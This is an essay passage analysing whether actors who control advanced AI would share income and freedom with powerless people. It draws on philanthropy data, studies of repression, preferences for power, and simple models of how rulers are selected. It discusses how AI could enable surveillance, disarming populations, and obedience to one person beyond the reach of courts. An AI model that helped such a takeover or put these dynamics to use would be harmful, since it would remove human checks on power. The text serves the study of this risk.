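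Lake reports in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (2026) that the Giving Pledge called these findings misleading because they excluded gifts to foundations. But such gifts make up 80 per cent of the $206 billion, and the Arnolds also gave mostly to their own foundation. Lake adds that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76 per cent of his wealth, compared with 30 per cent for Buffett, although Buffett has given more in dollars. Signing is evidently an unreliable guide to how much a person will give.

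Most very rich Americans give a smaller share. According to ThinkAdvisor (2024), Forbes found that a third of the 400 richest had given away less than 1 per cent of their fortunes and only ten people had given 20 per cent or more. In another Forbes ranking, reprinted by Graphic Online, 74 per cent had given less than 5 per cent, the highest proportion since the magazine began scoring them in 2020, and fortunes had risen faster than gifts. Forbes leaves out money still held in foundations, so these figures understate how much people have set aside.

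If giving 1 per cent were enough, as it might be for an actor with $10,000 trillion a year, up to two-thirds of these people would meet the standard. But that 1 per cent is the total of a lifetime's gifts, while people without other income would need money every year. Much present giving goes to universities, museums and hospitals that the donors choose. Donors also get tax relief and admiration, which an AI-empowered actor might not want.

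Sign-ups to the Giving Pledge have slowed as fortunes have grown. More than a hundred billionaires joined in the first five years but only a few dozen in the past five, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*. Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, counts four new signatories in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The technology investor Peter Thiel says he has encouraged people to withdraw and that most signatories he has talked to regret signing.

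### People who can fight back

Living people can riot, sabotage machines and overthrow governments, so someone who wants to keep power has a motive to weaken them first. Nobody has such a motive toward people who have not been born.

Mohseni's model gives a rough idea of how strong the motive to disarm people could be. The most that the controllers of AI would concede to everyone else is (1 − θ) + γ, where γ is the loss that others could inflict. If γ is 0.05, removing that threat could save the controllers up to 5 per cent of full output, so they might gain by spending 4 per cent on surveillance and armed drones. The same threat would protect people if disarming them cost more than sharing with them.

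Governments have responded in both ways. Oman's sultan spent oil money on his people after a rebellion, but political scientists regularly find that governments answer challenges with repression. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, in *Draining the Sea* (2004), found that governments were more likely to kill civilians on a large scale when fighting guerrillas with strong popular support.

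AI seems to make repression easier. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that unrest led local governments in China to buy more facial-recognition systems, which then reduced later unrest. This suggests that people may be in most danger while they can still do some damage. An actor whose only motive was to remove a threat would have no further reason to attack people once they were harmless, but it would have no reason to support them either.

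### Power as a goal

Warming is a by-product of burning coal for electricity, so people will stop causing it if they can get the same electricity more cheaply from the sun. A cheaper substitute would not satisfy someone who wants other people to obey him, because obedience is his goal.

Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman tested whether people want power over others for its own sake in *Preferences for Power* (2020). A substantial minority of their players accepted less money to decide how much somebody else would get, even though the power brought them no other benefit. The stakes were small, and the experiment cannot show how common this preference is among people who run governments or AI companies. But it shows that some people will give up money for power over others, whereas the formula for generosity assumes that the actor cares only about income.

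A ruler who enjoys power might still feed his subjects well, since comfortable people can also be obedient. He would be much less likely to let them vote him out or move somewhere he did not control. The climate record, which is mostly about money, may therefore be a better guide to how much income powerless people would receive than to how much freedom they would keep.

### Voters and courts

Some climate policy exists because voters and judges forced governments to act. Germany, for example, tightened its targets after a court ruling. Similarly, British governments kept paying for patrols against the slave trade partly because abolitionists could vote. Governments would therefore have done less than the record shows if nobody could put pressure on them.

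Famines show how much this pressure can matter to living people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in a working democracy with a free press. Tens of millions of Chinese people starved between 1959 and 1961 under a government they could not remove or openly criticise. Being alive, able to speak and compatriots of their rulers was not enough to save them.

A court order has force only if somebody carries it out. Today police officers, clerks and bank staff do this, and they can also refuse unlawful orders from a president. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed one person, a judge might be unable to enforce a ruling against that person. AI developers do not yet have this immunity. OpenAI, for example, kept its charity in formal control because two attorneys general still had legal power over it.

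### The people who win

The 68 per cent of players who took a fair share were ordinary Americans who had signed up for small online jobs. Whoever wins a race for power may be less restrained, because restraint can mean losing. Let p be the proportion of restrained people among the contestants and k the number of times likelier each unrestrained person is to win. The chance that the winner is restrained is

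p / (p + k(1 − p))

If p is 0.68, this is 68 per cent when restraint does not affect the chance of winning (k = 1), 52 per cent when unrestrained contestants are twice as likely to win, and 35 per cent when they are four times as likely.

The size of k is unknown. In 2019 Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined earlier studies and found that people with psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders. Power may also change the people who hold it. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some players leaders and let them divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

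Giving away a fortune also makes a person less rich. Only 19 of the 50 largest American donors in 2025 were among the country's 400 richest people, according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that Buffett was the only one of the 12 richest Americans to have given away more than 10 per cent. Power may work similarly, since a developer that shares its technology or accepts a long pause is less likely to end up ahead. The people who end up with the most power could therefore be those who were least willing to give any up.

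While developers still need help, some pressures push in the other direction. Engineers can refuse to work for someone they distrust, and investors may prefer a careful manager to a reckless one. This would favor people who seem trustworthy, and some of them would really be trustworthy.

### One ruler for many generations

The Intergenerational Goods Game can also show what happens if one person's character decides the outcome for a long time. Suppose a single decider replaces each group of five and has a 68 per cent chance of taking no more than a fair share. If chance picks a new decider every generation, the probability that five in a row show restraint is

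0.68^5 ≈ 0.15

If the same ruler decides every time and never changes, it stays at 68 per cent.

| Over five generations | New decider each time | One lasting ruler |
|---|---|---|
| All five decisions show restraint | 15% | 68% |
| Some do and some do not | 85% | 0% |
| None does | 0.3% | 32% |

A lasting ruler looks better when a single bad decision can ruin everything, because there is only one chance to pick the wrong person. But regular changes of ruler are safer if later people can repair the damage, since five bad rulers in a row are very unlikely. For example, a kinder successor could easily reverse a cut in people's income, but a lasting ruler would have no successor.

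The 68 per cent figure is also optimistic. If the race for power favoured unrestrained people by four to one, the lasting ruler's chance of success would fall to 35 per cent. If instead the ruler were picked at random, but a restrained ruler had a 5 per cent chance of turning selfish before each later decision, the chance of success would be 55 per cent. No person lives for five generations, but a government or firm might last that long if its AI systems kept carrying out its founder's wishes.

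Two owners of Amazon shares show how much can depend on character. MacKenzie Scott received hers when she divorced Jeff Bezos, the company's founder. She gave away $7.2 billion in 2025, which Angelo reports is more than Bezos has given in his lifetime. According to Lake's *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America’s $19.2 billion in megagifts* (2026), her gifts made up a third of the money given in the largest American donations that year. Charities can approach other donors if one refuses, but people who depended on a single AI-empowered actor would have no one else to ask.

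### Direction and strength of the evidence

The table compares each difference with what the climate record alone would predict.

| Difference from climate | Effect on restraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Victims are alive and identifiable | More | Weak: large replications found no effect of identifying a victim, and surveys on future lives conflict |
| Victims can speak | More | Moderate: laboratory results, but powerful people can avoid listening |
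| Victims do not owe their existence to the harm | Slightly more, if any | Moderate evidence that this matters little |
| Harm is direct | More against violence, little against neglect | Moderate, though AI can put distance between people and the harm they order |
| No rivals to blame | More after one actor wins, less during the race | Moderate for the first, mostly argument for the second |
| Generosity costs a tiny share of wealth | More | Clear arithmetic, uncertain future wealth, mixed record among the very rich |
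| Victims can resist | Usually less | Fairly strong: many governments have answered threats with repression |
| Some people want power for itself | Less, especially over freedom | Moderate: laboratory evidence, with unknown frequency among leaders |
| Voters and courts may lose their hold | Less | Strong that this pressure matters, weak on whether AI will remove it |
| Winners may be unusually unrestrained | Less | Weak to moderate: small personality differences, unknown effect of an AI race |
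| One person may decide for a long time | Either | Simple arithmetic based on choices worth about 50 cents |
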